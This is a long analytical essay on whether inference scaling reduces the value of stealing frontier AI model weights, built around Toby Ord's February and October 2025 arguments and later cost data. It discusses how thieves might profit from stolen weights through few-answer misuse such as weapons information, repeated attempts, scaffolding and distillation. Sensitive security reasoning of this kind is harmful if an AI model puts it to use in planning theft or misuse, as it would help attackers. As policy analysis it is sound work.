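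Figures in an appendix to the Forethought essay make it possible to check the table's shares without using prices. Ord estimated that a GPT-4-level model trains on about 10 trillion tokens and generates about 1,000 tokens per answer. Compute per token depends on model size in both training and use, so size cancels out, and the share of compute that theft saves is training tokens divided by all tokens. With 1.2 billion answers, the model generates 1.2 trillion tokens, and theft saves 89% of the compute. With 100 times as many tokens per answer, it saves 8%. Both shares match the table.

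Ord said that he had simplified the arithmetic. His figures leave out that a token takes about three times as much compute in training as in use, according to Epoch AI, because training involves calculating how to change the weights as well as making the prediction. Including this factor raises the shares to 96% and 20%. Theft still saves a smaller share of the compute after a hundredfold increase in inference, but the saving is harder to dismiss at a fifth than at a twelfth.

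The example is also small compared with the leading services. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, once said the company generated about 100 billion tokens a day. At 1,000 tokens per answer, that is about 36 billion answers a year, or 30 times as many as in the example. Even at one cent each, they would cost about $365 million, and free weights would save only a fifth of the total. So even before reasoning models, stealing the weights would have saved a thief only a minority of the cost of competing with ChatGPT for customers.

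Even a small share can be a large sum. The thief in the example saves $100 million whether a query costs a cent or a dollar. Nevo put the budget for an operation by a leading state hacking group at up to $10 million, so the theft would save at least ten times its cost in both cases. The share is therefore more useful for judging how far theft lowers the barrier to running a model at scale than for judging whether a rich thief would attempt it.

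Such a thief is limited by chips as well as money. Ord cited Amodei's estimate that the chips used to train a leading model could afterwards run millions of copies of it. If each copy needs 100 times as much inference compute, the same chips can run only 1% as many copies, and the same reduction applies to a thief's chips.

### What the argument assumes

The low share in the example depends on three assumptions: training compute stops growing, the thief uses the model on a large scale, and there is no cheaper way to get the same answers.

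This result depends on a plateau in training. According to Epoch AI's dashboard, the cost of training frontier models is rising 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, the $100 million training cost in the example would reach about $1.2 billion in two years. At a dollar per query, theft would then save half of the total cost instead of 8%.

Developers also have reason to avoid using so much more compute on inference than on training, if they can. Suppose a company uses 1 unit of compute on training and 100 on inference. If ten times the training allows it to cut inference tenfold at the same performance, it can use 10 on each and reduce the total from 101 to 20. Epoch AI generalised this into a rule for the split that minimises total compute. If one order of magnitude of training replaces 1.4 of inference, as Ord's 0.7 implies, the company should put about 58% of its compute into training. A thief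 who used the model as heavily as its developer's customers would then avoid more than half of the developer's total compute. A training share as low as 8% is plausible only if additional training has stopped working, so that the company can no longer use it to reduce inference.

That was a reasonable guess in February 2025. The compute used to train leading models had grown about fivefold a year until 2024, and Ord thought growth had since slowed by an unknown amount. For a while he seemed to be right, because GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, though Epoch AI expected OpenAI's next flagship model to use more. But other companies had kept increasing their training compute. Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, some 50 times the pre-training compute that Ord gave in *How Well Does RL Scale?*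 for OpenAI's models of the o3 period. In November 2026, Epoch AI still reported fivefold annual growth since 2020.

Ord could reply that pre-training had stalled, as he maintained in October 2025, and that much of the growth was in reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and learns from its successes. But a plateau in pre-training alone is not enough for the argument, because T in the formula depends on everything the developer spent to produce the weights, and a thief avoids paying for reinforcement learning too.

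Ord stated the assumption about scale explicitly, with the phrase "at anything like the scale current leading models are used". His appendix notes that someone with a single question could have the model generate trillions of tokens before the cost became significant compared with the cost of training. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), a revised version from October, accounted for thieves who want only a few answers.

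The mix of tasks matters even to a thief who operates at scale. Ord pointed out that a user can spend 1,000 times the normal amount on a hard mathematics problem and nothing extra on an easy question. If one query in a hundred needs a dollar's worth of reasoning and the rest cost a cent each, the average is about two cents. Theft then saves 81% in the example, and the thief can still use the model's full ability whenever a task requires it.

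The cost of getting the same answers has also fallen since Ord wrote. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering was dropping five- to tenfold a year. *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*, Epoch AI's February 2026 reply to Ord, gave roughly the same range. In one example, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens in April 2025 to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. Tokens from the newer model cost more, so the cost of reaching that score fell about threefold in eight months.

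If inference gets cheaper five- to tenfold a year while training gets cheaper fourfold, theft saves a growing share of the total cost. In the example with a dollar per query, that share rises from 8% to between 12% and 34% after two years, even though the sum saved falls from $100 million to about $6 million. Only part of the fall in inference prices helps someone with an old stolen file. Better chips and more efficient software make any weights cheaper to run, but some of the fall comes from newer models reasoning more briefly, as GPT-5.2 does compared with o4-mini, and this doesn't make the older weights cheaper to run. To get that benefit, a thief would have to obtain newer weights or use distillation, which means paying for the stolen model's long reasoning once and training a smaller model to imitate it.

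Epoch AI cautioned that distilled models tend to be brittle and that tests may overstate their abilities. Distilled models that do work well weaken Ord's premise that a thief must keep paying high running costs. They can also support his conclusion that stolen weights lose value, because there is less reason to steal an expensive model when anyone can legally use a cheap one.

### The parallel claim about open-weight models

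Ord applied the same reasoning to open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. If such a model needs vast amounts of inference, its users have to pay for much of its ability themselves. They would prefer an equally capable model that got all its ability from pre-training, which the developer would already have paid for. He concluded that open-weight models could become less useful, less dangerous as a way of spreading harmful abilities, and less strategically important.

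The practical obstacles are smaller for open-weight models than for stolen ones, because users can rent an open-weight model from a business that hosts it. They still have to pay for every token of reasoning, which is the part of the cost that matters to Ord.

Whether the model is less dangerous depends on the comparison. Ord compared it with an imagined model of the same ability that is cheap to run. It is less dangerous than that model, because fewer people can afford to use it at full strength. Nesov and Cirstea, who had worried in September 2024 about open-weight models improving after release, compared the same weights before and after the discovery of long reasoning. On that comparison the danger grows, because the weights can still do everything they could do before at the same price, and anyone willing to pay for more reasoning can get more out of them. The same is true of stolen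 weights. Ord's comparison is the right one for deciding whether developers make theft more harmful to society by scaling training or by scaling inference, but it does not show that a file worth guarding in 2023 had become less worth guarding by 2025.

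## October 2025: the reply that a thief may need only a few answers

In October 2025, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London non-profit, published a revised version of the February essay. Ord still held that stealing weights saves little for someone who runs a model at the scale of a commercial service. He added that some thieves may want only a few very good answers, and that inference scaling could help them.

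### What Ord changed

In the February essay, the section on theft was headed "Reducing the value of securing model weights". The October heading begins with "Somewhat". Ord made the same change in the abstract. If companies rapidly increase the inference they use at deployment, he now writes, both open-weight models and the protection of secret weights will matter "somewhat" less.

The scenario also now has training compute leveling off near GPT-5's instead of GPT-4's, while inference still grows a hundredfold. Ord reached almost the same conclusion about large-scale use: free weights bring "relatively little economic benefit" when running costs make up most of the total. He dropped the remark that the cost of training an equivalent model falls about fourfold a year, as well as the formula with the factor of 0.7. He kept only the range it was based on and noted that the gains often level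 off after a few orders of magnitude.

Ord's main addition is a paragraph on misuse. A thief who wants "high performance on a small number of tasks" does not have to run the model at scale, and so avoids the high running costs of a large service. Ord's example is someone seeking information needed to obtain chemical or biological weapons. If performance rises with inference, he wrote, "a larger number of models can reach the requisite performance". He also added a sentence to the section on open-weight models saying that the same risks could increase there. The report gives no reason for these changes.

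Ord's February essay already contained both parts of the new argument, but he had not applied them to theft. One was a remark in the appendix about a user with a single question. The other was his warning, published by Forethought in a passage about laws that regulate models by training compute, that someone might use 100,000 times the normal inference on "a small number of important tasks".

Ord's new claim is about how many models are dangerous, which is slightly different from how dangerous one stolen model is. By his February rule, a hundredfold increase in inference has about the same effect as 25 times the training compute. If a harmful task once required the best model, models with as little as a twenty-fifth of its training compute could now be good enough, and a thief could choose whichever had the weakest protection. But some of those models may have open weights, in which case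 no theft is needed. The argument therefore matters most to theft while several models with secret weights can do the task and no open-weight model can.

### Twenty answers at $3,000 each

The cost-share formula from the discussion of Ord's first version, T / (T + N × c), gives a very different result for this kind of thief. Suppose again that training cost $100 million. The thief wants 20 hard answers and pays $3,000 for each, the figure that people usually quoted for o3's highest setting:

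running cost = 20 × $3,000 = $60,000

share saved by theft = $100,000,000 / $100,060,000 = 99.94%

When a thief needs only a few answers, the price of each hardly affects the share of the total cost that theft saves. At $30,000 an answer, the highest estimate for o3, 20 answers cost $600,000, and theft still saves more than 99% of the total. At $3,000 an answer, the thief would need roughly 33,000 answers before running the model cost as much as training it. Theft saved only 8% in the earlier example because the thief ran 1.2 billion queries, even though each cost just $1.

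The 99.94% figure needs some care because it compares theft with training a model from scratch, and nobody would spend $100 million on training to get 20 answers. A more realistic comparison is with paying the developer. If the developer sells access to the model, a customer can get the same 20 answers for the same $60,000. The thief may even pay more, since finding and setting up machines that can hold the whole model adds expense, and the thief would use them only briefly.

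So for a small number of questions, theft saves little or no money compared with buying access, but it prevents the developer from seeing or refusing the questions. The argument therefore applies only to people whose questions are harmful or secret, as in Ord's example, and to models that nobody can rent.

Inference scaling also makes no difference to a thief whose questions are easy for the model. A harmful answer that takes only a few hundred tokens costs less than a cent whether or not the model can reason for longer. The new danger comes from tasks that the model can do only with a long answer.

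### Different comparisons

As with open-weight models, whether long thinking makes a stolen model more or less dangerous depends on what it is compared with. The table below illustrates this using Ord's hundredfold increase in inference. It assumes a direct answer of 670 tokens at RAND's half a cent per thousand tokens, and a problem that the original weights cannot solve with a direct answer. The last row shows a model that reaches the same level through 25 times the training compute. It would have about five times as many weights, so each token would cost about five times as much.

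| What the thief holds | Cost of one hard answer | Cost of 20 | Number that $1,000 buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original weights, answering directly | Not available | Not available | None |
| The same weights with 100 times the inference | 34 cents | $6.70 | About 3,000 |
| An equally able model that answers directly | 1.7 cents | 34 cents | About 60,000 |

Long thinking makes the stolen weights more dangerous than they were, because they can now solve the problem. They are still less dangerous than the equally able model, whose answers cost a twentieth as much. The extra cost matters to somebody who wants tens of thousands of answers, but in this example a thief who wants 20 pays less than $7 with either model. The extra cost would matter more at o3's prices, where the poorest thieves could not afford even one answer.

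When Ord chose the equally able model for his comparison in February, he was asking what would change if companies put their additional compute into inference instead of pre-training. He gave a similar example in his 80,000 Hours interview. If a company needs a model two generations beyond GPT-4 and gets there through inference instead of training, he said, each use takes 10,000 times as much compute, and work that might have cost a dollar an hour costs $10,000 an hour. Ord expected such prices to fall, and he thought the speed of the fall would determine how quickly the technology spread.

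The forum post *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* made a similar comparison when it called such models easier to steal but "harder to do anything with unless you are very wealthy". It was comparing their running cost with the cost people had expected before o1, which it put about a thousand times lower.

In *The Inference Gap*, a 2026 conference poster, Caparelli Piochi argued that regulators can no longer judge a finished model by its training compute alone, because the same weights perform differently with different inference budgets. One example was DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model that took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train. That is roughly a third of the level at which the European Union presumes a model could pose a systemic risk, yet R1 matched o1's reported performance.

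Caparelli Piochi proposed testing models for dangerous capabilities at the highest inference budget that the developer offers to users. That would suit a model behind an API, where the developer controls the budget, but it would understate what a stolen copy can do, because the thief could run it with a larger budget.

The paragraph Ord added in October also keeps the weights fixed and considers what more inference adds to them. His revised report therefore makes both comparisons, one with large-scale users in mind and the other with people who have a few harmful questions.

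### How a stolen file can gain value

RAND's Nevo argued in 2024 that a stolen model keeps any dangerous ability it had on the day of the theft. With inference scaling, the same model may become more useful to its holder over time, even without further training.

The simplest reason is that chips improve. At Epoch AI's rate of 49% more performance per dollar each year, the 20 answers that cost $60,000 would cost about $18,000 three years later. More efficient software for running models could lower the cost further.

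Cheaper computing also pays for more attempts. If each attempt has a probability p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model succeeds at a task 5% of the time, a thief who can afford 14 attempts has a 51% chance of at least one success. After three years of chip improvements, the same money would buy 46 attempts, and the chance would rise to 91%. Repeated attempts only help if the thief can recognise a successful one.

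Better scaffolding is a third reason. Other people develop it, often in public, and a thief can use it with old weights.

In June 2026, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, grouped improvements like these under the name "non-model gains", meaning gains in ability that do not come from a better underlying model. The paper, from researchers at Google DeepMind and GovAI, is mainly about the limits of testing a model before release. It distinguishes three kinds:

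- *Inference gain* comes from more compute at the time of use. In one of the paper's examples, a new way of combining many attempts let a small open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with only 4 billion weights, perform on a par with OpenAI's o3-mini.
- *Systems gain* comes from tools, scaffolding and additional training for a narrow purpose. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, for instance, combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger. According to the paper, it was the first such agent to discover a previously unknown security flaw in software.
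- *Asset gain* comes from combining the model with something that its developer and testers did not have, such as classified data, government expertise or special equipment.

All three can make a stolen model more capable, but they favour different thieves. Inference gain favours people with money and chips. Systems gain is often cheap, and Goemans and colleagues point out that a good scaffold design spreads freely once people know it. Asset gain favours governments, which could combine stolen weights with secret research that no outside tester has seen, so the developer could not know in advance what the result could do. Goemans and colleagues cite work in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pre-training compute would, but they found the likely size of asset gains very hard to estimate.

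They suggest that developers ask what someone with given resources could get out of a model over a given time, rather than look for the absolute limit of its ability. They also recommend testing models again after release, as new techniques appear. If a model behind an API does badly on a new test, the developer can add safeguards, but if the model has been stolen, the developer would learn only that the theft had become more serious.

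*Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) describes how scaffolding and compression, such as storing each weight with fewer digits, have brought abilities that once required frontier systems to models that run with few resources. The same techniques can make a stolen frontier model cheaper to run.

But they also improve the models that anyone can download, so a stolen model may become more capable while losing its lead over free alternatives. Its absolute capability matters if the thief wants to do something dangerous, but its lead matters more for judging how much harm the theft itself added, because the thief could have used a free model instead.

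The paper on non-model gains also answers the objection that the base model still limits what inference and scaffolding can achieve. It concedes that many of the most impressive systems, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier. But it replies that, even if the upper limit stays where it is, more people can reach a dangerous level as the abilities available to everyone improve. Both points apply to theft. The best weights are still the ones to steal if the base model sets the limit, but protecting only those weights leaves more of the danger untouched if lesser models become good enough. The paper counts access controls for weights among the measures aimed at the model, and suggests that the relative returns on such measures may diminish.

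### When more thinking does not help

A thief who needs only a few answers benefits from spending more compute on each one only if the answers keep improving. Ord acknowledged in October that current techniques often reach a plateau "that cannot be exceeded by any amount of additional compute", and that getting past one takes substantial research and engineering. A thief who can't do that research could still wait for someone else to publish it.

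An experiment from 2026 shows both gains and plateaus with the same weights. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) collects 68 open conjectures associated with the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Bloom, who runs the main website on Erdős's problems, chose conjectures whose solution would merit a paper in a leading journal. Five models each had one attempt per problem and could spend up to $300 on it. They had to write their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems, and the other four models solved none.

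Adamczewski and Bloom then gave GPT-6 Astra further attempts, some with more money or a different scaffold, which raised the number of problems it had solved from two to five. It solved two of the additional problems in only one of three attempts, so anyone who had stopped after a single failure would probably have underestimated the model. One of the successful attempts cost $1,384, far above the original limit. Another 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining problems produced no solutions. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the original round.

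This also shows why the price of a successful attempt is a poor guide to what a thief would pay. The two solutions in the original round cost $218 and $247, but with 68 attempts at $300 and only two successes, the expected cost of a solution was about $10,000. That figure is an average over many problems, and a thief usually wants the answer to a particular one. If that problem is among the 56, the cost may be far higher, or no amount of inference may be enough.

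Lean checks proofs automatically, which makes it easy to know when to stop trying. Few fields outside formal mathematics have such a check, and Ord wrote in both versions that inference helps most where people can verify the solution objectively, as in some mathematics and programming. This weakens his example of misuse, because many answers in chemistry and biology can only be verified by laboratory work. Voting among many attempts had also barely helped o1 on hard science questions. Longer reasoning may still help with chemistry and biology tasks that take many steps.

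### What hard answers cost in 2026

By late 2026, there was much better evidence about the cost of difficult work than the price of o3's puzzles, and some of that work was very cheap. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra solved 49. The whole set cost $116 at the prices OpenAI charges customers, or $2.33 per problem, so 20 answers would cost less than $50.

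These were problems in which a researcher adapts known techniques to a new case and gets a number that others can check. Longer projects cost more. In *FrontierPhysics* (2026), a test of complete physics research tasks, the same model at its highest setting cost about $27 per task on average. The median was $15, and one task in 20 cost more than $90. The averages include failed attempts.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) gives the cost of a more original result. HAWK was a candidate for an American standard for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge. It had survived two years of expert review when Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, found a way to halve its effective key length. This reduced the work needed to break a key in the smallest version of HAWK from about 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸. The search took about 60 hours and cost roughly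 $100,000 at API prices.

One researcher, who worked with the model mostly on project management, knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in the mathematics behind HAWK, so a thief might not need rare expertise either. The result was also easy to check, because the attack runs as a program and either recovers the key or does not. A second result in the same announcement was harder to check. For another $100,000 or so, the model improved an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. The model found the method in about a week, but two researchers then took nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. A thief would also need people to check such results, and the cost of running the model would not include their time.

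The proof that solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, is at the expensive end. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), some 10,000 agents worked on it at once, generated about 130 billion tokens, and reached the solution 88 hours after the effort began. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that company executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

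Willison (2026) calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used across all the problems it tried would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. At the same rate, the tokens for Navier–Stokes alone would cost $6.5 million. OpenAI used a stronger, unreleased model, so the true cost may have been quite different.

The next table applies the cost-share formula to 20 answers of each kind, again with an assumed training cost of $100 million. The Erdős figure includes failed attempts.

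| Kind of answer | Cost of one | Cost of 20 | Share saved by theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research calculation in physics | $2.33 | $47 | Over 99.99% |
| Open Erdős problem | About $10,000 | $200,000 | 99.8% |
| Attack like the one on HAWK | About $100,000 | $2 million | 98% |
| Proof like the one for Navier–Stokes | About $6.5 million | $130 million | 43% |

Running the model costs more than training it only in the last row, so Ord's point about thieves who want a few answers holds for almost any task with a known price. It would also hold for a single Navier–Stokes proof, whose 130 billion tokens are about 1.3% of the 10 trillion that Ord gave for training a GPT-4-level model.

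Even with a large saving, the thief may not be able to afford the bill, which ranges from less than $50 to $130 million. The thief also needs enough chips at one time, which a bill in dollars doesn't measure. The Navier–Stokes agents together produced about 410,000 tokens per second. Someone with a hundredth of that capacity would need a year to produce as many tokens as the whole run, assuming that the work could proceed at that pace. OpenAI's staff also redirected agents from other problems, passed ideas between groups and switched to a newer version of the model during the run. A thief with a single stolen file could do the first two but would have no newer version to switch to.

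These figures probably understate what a thief would spend to get one particular answer, because companies tend to announce successes. In August 2026, OpenAI presented solutions to ten mathematical problems that had cost less than $2,000 each. Willison (2026) pointed out that the company had not said how many other problems it had spent that much on without success. For Navier–Stokes, OpenAI did publish a total that included its work on other problems, which used more than half of the tokens.

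In other ways the figures may be too high. Most are customer prices, which can include a profit for the developer, and they will probably fall. The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours* reports that OpenAI's Noam Brown called the Navier–Stokes run a "very expensive process" but added that running costs tend to drop as companies become more efficient. A thief could wait until running the model costs less. How close a thief could get to the developer's running costs depends on hardware and skill.

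The physics calculations also allow a comparison between stealing a leading model and downloading a free one. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a Chinese open-weight model, solved 27 of the 50 problems at about 75 cents each. GPT-6 Astra solved all of those and 22 more. DeepSeek's model ran in the same scaffold and had no spending limit. Chandra and colleagues ran each model only once, but DeepSeek's model generated 25 times as many tokens as GPT-6 Astra and still solved little more than half as many problems. On this test, someone who had only the free weights could not have matched GPT-6 Astra by letting the model think for longer.

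## Whether the added compute went into the weights or into their use

GPT-6 Astra solved more of those physics problems than DeepSeek's free model did, with a twenty-fifth of the tokens. OpenAI's training had given Astra's weights an advantage that DeepSeek's model could not make up for by thinking longer. How much theft matters therefore depends on where developers use their extra compute. Stolen weights already include the benefit of compute used to run models during training, but a thief has to supply the compute used at deployment again for every task.

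In the cost-share formula, T / (T + N × c), inference during training counts toward T, and inference at deployment counts toward c. Suppose training costs $100 million, a year of heavy use costs $100 million, and the developer then spends another $900 million on compute, for a total of $1.1 billion. If all of the added money goes into longer answers, a thief who uses the model as heavily for a year pays $1 billion and saves 9% of the total. If it all goes into training, the same thief pays $100 million and saves 91%.

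Ord's February 2025 essay for Forethought discussed inference during training as a source of faster progress and greater secrecy. He did not discuss what it would mean for someone who stole a model's weights, but the implications are fairly clear from the mechanism he described.

### How long thinking ends up in the weights

A developer can have a reasoning model make many long attempts at each of a large set of problems with checkable answers, then train the next model on the attempts that succeed. Willison (2025) quoted the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, who thought the point of a model like o1 was largely "to generate training data for the next model". When o1 reached a right answer, OpenAI could cut the dead ends from the transcript and train on the rest. In an essay on models that learn from AI output, Gwern explains that training a model on the best of n attempts teaches it to be as smart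 as n copies of itself working together.

Some invented numbers show who pays. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem 5% of the time, using 10,000 tokens per attempt. With 64 attempts it has a 96% chance of at least one success, and at RAND's half a cent per thousand tokens the attempts cost $3.20. The developer makes 64 attempts at each of a million practice problems, at a cost of $3.2 million, and trains the next model on the successes. If that model now gets such problems right first time, each costs 5 cents. A thief with the older weights pays $3.20 per problem. A thief with the newer weights pays 5 cents, and nothing towards the $3.2 million. (Real training would not work this well.)

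Model outputs can also go into pre-training. Ord suspected that developers had run short of good text rather than text in general, since the public web still held about 30 times as much unused text as a GPT-4-level model trains on. A reasoning model could write proofs and programs, and the developer could keep those that pass a check. In less clear-cut subjects, the model could draft many essays, revise them several times and keep the best, or go through human writing and discard the worst.

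Ord's main example was AlphaGo Zero, a program that DeepMind trained in 2017 to play the board game Go. It learned by playing against itself in a repeated cycle:

1. A neural network takes a position and estimates how likely a skilled player is to choose each move, and who will win.
2. A search procedure runs the network thousands of times before each move, following possible moves and replies. This finds better moves than the network's first guess.
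3. Two copies of the network, both with search, play 25,000 games against each other.
4. Further training brings the network's first guess closer to the moves that the search favoured, and its forecasts closer to the actual results.
5. The cycle starts again with the improved network, which also makes the search stronger.

The second step adds ability through inference, and the fourth puts much of that ability into the weights. After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had trained for months and beaten the champion Lee Sedol. After 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to none. It stopped improving after 40 days and 29 million games. Ord gives the final strengths as Elo ratings, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning.

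| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 |
| Best human players | Low 3,000s |
| AlphaGo Zero without search | 3,055 |

Anyone who stole the finished network would have had a player of roughly professional standard that needed no search, without having to run the 29 million practice games. With search, the same network is 2,130 Elo points stronger and should lose only about one game in 200,000 to the network alone. The thief would have to run that search, but one game needs only about a 29-millionth of the search used in training, if every move gets the same amount. In Go, inference during training made the weights stronger at every level of deployment compute, and inference at deployment was still useful.

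Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so every practice game produces a reliable training signal. Ord thought a similar cycle might work for language models, but that it could also level off quickly, need ever larger models, take too long per round or require years of engineering.

OpenAI's later results are consistent with this mechanism. o1 needed 10,000 submissions per problem to reach gold in the programming olympiad, and o3 did so within the normal limit of 50. GPT-5.2 matched o4-mini's score on the FrontierMath problems with about an eighth of the tokens. Neither comparison isolates the cause, because OpenAI may have improved the later models in other ways too.

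### Ord's case that most of the gain still costs money to use

Ord argued in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (October 2025) that most further progress from reasoning models would have to come from longer thinking at deployment. Reinforcement learning is the main way developers turn inference during training into better weights. Ord divided its benefit into two parts. After training, a model does somewhat better even if its answers stay the same length. It also learns to make good use of much longer chains of thought, about 30 times longer in one of his examples, and this contributed much more.

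The first reasoning models therefore took only about 1% more compute to train than the models they started from, but about 30 times as much inference compute to reach their headline scores. A thief who cannot pay for the longer answers gets only the smaller part of the benefit. But longer answers need not be expensive. Thirty times a 670-token answer is about 20,000 tokens, which costs 10 cents at RAND's price.

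Ord then compared the two charts in OpenAI's announcement of o1. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score on the AIME mathematics exam from about 20% to 80%. A hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it from about 33% to 66%, so reinforcement learning needs twice as many orders of magnitude of compute for the same gain. A chart from the launch of o3 showed a rise from about 26% to 88% as reinforcement learning compute grew 10,000-fold. Ord combined these slopes with the earlier research on training and inference to get rough equivalents.

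| Improvement | Through pre-training | Through inference per task | Through reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME score from 20% to 80% | No estimate | 100-fold | 10,000-fold |
| One generation, such as GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 100-fold | 1,000-fold | 1,000,000-fold |

Companies accepted such poor returns because reinforcement learning initially used very little compute. When it takes 1% as much compute as pre-training, a tenfold increase adds only 9% to the total. Once it takes as much as pre-training, a tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord thought xAI had reached that point with Grok 4 in July 2025 and that its competitors were not far behind. After that, he expected longer reasoning to be the only affordable way to keep improving models by adding compute, and whoever runs the model pays for the longer reasoning.

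Epoch AI replied in February 2026 that the framing was useful but the data on reinforcement learning were limited. Ord had read his slopes from charts that had no numbers on the compute axis and mostly covered one kind of mathematics exam. xAI's chart had no numbers either. Better training methods could also change the exchange rate. Epoch AI also objected that the cost of reaching a given level of ability was falling rapidly.

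Even if Ord's exchange rate is correct, reinforcement learning that gives the developer a poor return can still benefit a thief. On his figures, o3 had about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, and o1 needed about three times as many tokens to match it. In the earlier example of a model that costs $100 million to train and $1.2 billion a year to use, ten times as much reinforcement learning would raise the training cost to about $109 million and cut the yearly cost of the same work to $400 million. Theft would then save 21% of the total instead of 8%. If the thief used the better model for harder work with just as many tokens, the share saved would stay near 8%, but the thief would get better results for the money.

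Ord's estimate also covers only reinforcement learning, which is one of the ways added compute can improve the weights. If a developer puts a reasoning model's best outputs into the next model's pre-training data, the slope for reinforcement learning does not include the benefit.

### Whether training levelled off

Total training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to a November 2026 estimate by Epoch AI, and shows no sign of a plateau. Ord argued in February 2025 that theft would save a shrinking share of the cost, but that can happen only if this growth stops.

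The evidence on pre-training alone is less clear. OpenAI gave the disappointing GPT-4.5 little attention before withdrawing it, and Ord took this as evidence that pre-training had stalled. Some readers of his October essay disagreed. Earlier generations had each used about 100 times as much compute as the last, while GPT-4.5 used only 10 times as much, which is half the usual step in orders of magnitude, so these readers had expected a smaller improvement. Ord replied that OpenAI's reaction suggested the model had fallen short even of that smaller improvement.

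Even if pre-training had stalled, the weights would still have taken a lot of compute to reproduce. If half of Grok 4's training compute went to reinforcement learning, as Ord's reading of xAI's chart implies, that half alone was about 25 times the pre-training compute he gave for OpenAI's o3-era models.

The table sets these training figures beside the number of tokens that models used.

| Measure | Earlier | Later | Who pays when a thief runs the model |
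|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | About 10²⁵ operations (OpenAI's models of the o3 period, pre-training only) | 5 × 10²⁶ (Grok 4, July 2025) | The developer already has |
| Reinforcement learning relative to pre-training | About 1% (first reasoning models) | Roughly equal (Grok 4) | The developer already has |
| Tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath | 43 million (o4-mini, April 2025) | 5 million (GPT-5.2, December 2025) | The thief |
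| Tokens for one record-setting result | 57 million (o3 on an ARC-AGI puzzle, December 2024) | 130 billion (the Navier–Stokes proof, September 2026) | The thief |

Developers put more compute into both training and inference. As training compute grew, models needed fewer tokens to match an earlier result, and developers then spent far more tokens on problems that had been out of reach. Ord was right that the hardest work would require enormous amounts of inference, but he had assumed that training would not advance. Companies rarely publish how they divide their compute, so the split for the leading models of late 2026 is uncertain.

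### What a thief can do with distillation

A thief can also turn inference compute into better weights by training a smaller model on the stolen model's answers. Anyone with the stolen weights can generate as many answers as their hardware allows, and no developer can stop them. DeepSeek trained small versions of its R1 model on about 800,000 examples, probably 1 to 10 billion tokens, and one with 7 billion weights beat GPT-4o on several hard mathematics tests. Generating that much text would cost $5,000 to $50,000 at half a cent per thousand tokens.

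Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much the thief plans to use the model:

tasks needed to break even = one-off cost of distillation / saving per task

Suppose the text and the training together cost $100,000, and the smaller model does a task for 10 cents that the stolen one does for a dollar. The thief breaks even after about 111,000 tasks, so distillation is no use to a thief who wants only 20 answers. In the example with 1.2 billion queries a year, the running cost falls from $1.2 billion to $120 million, and the share of the total that theft saves rises from 8% to 45%. Distillation thus helps most in the case where Ord expected running costs to protect the developer.

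The smaller model will not have all of the original's abilities. Epoch AI warns that distilled models tend to be brittle, which matters most for unusual or very hard tasks. The thief would still have to run the original for those. The smaller model is better suited to routine work in large volumes.

A thief also has better material to learn from than a customer does. AlphaGo Zero's network learned from the probabilities its search gave to all the moves, which contain more information than the chosen move alone. Someone with a language model's weights can record its probabilities for every possible next token and read its full reasoning. Customers usually get the finished answer and, at most, a summary of the reasoning.

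### Distillation without theft

Even so, finished answers are useful for training, and a rival can buy them. Willison's estimate for the Navier–Stokes work used a price of $50 per million tokens for GPT-6 Astra. Nevo put the upper budget for an operation by a leading state hacking group at $10 million, which would buy 200 billion tokens of answers at that price. A company with its own engineers and chips may have little need to steal the weights.

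American officials say this has happened on a large scale. In April 2026 the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that such campaigns let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 8 September the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI.

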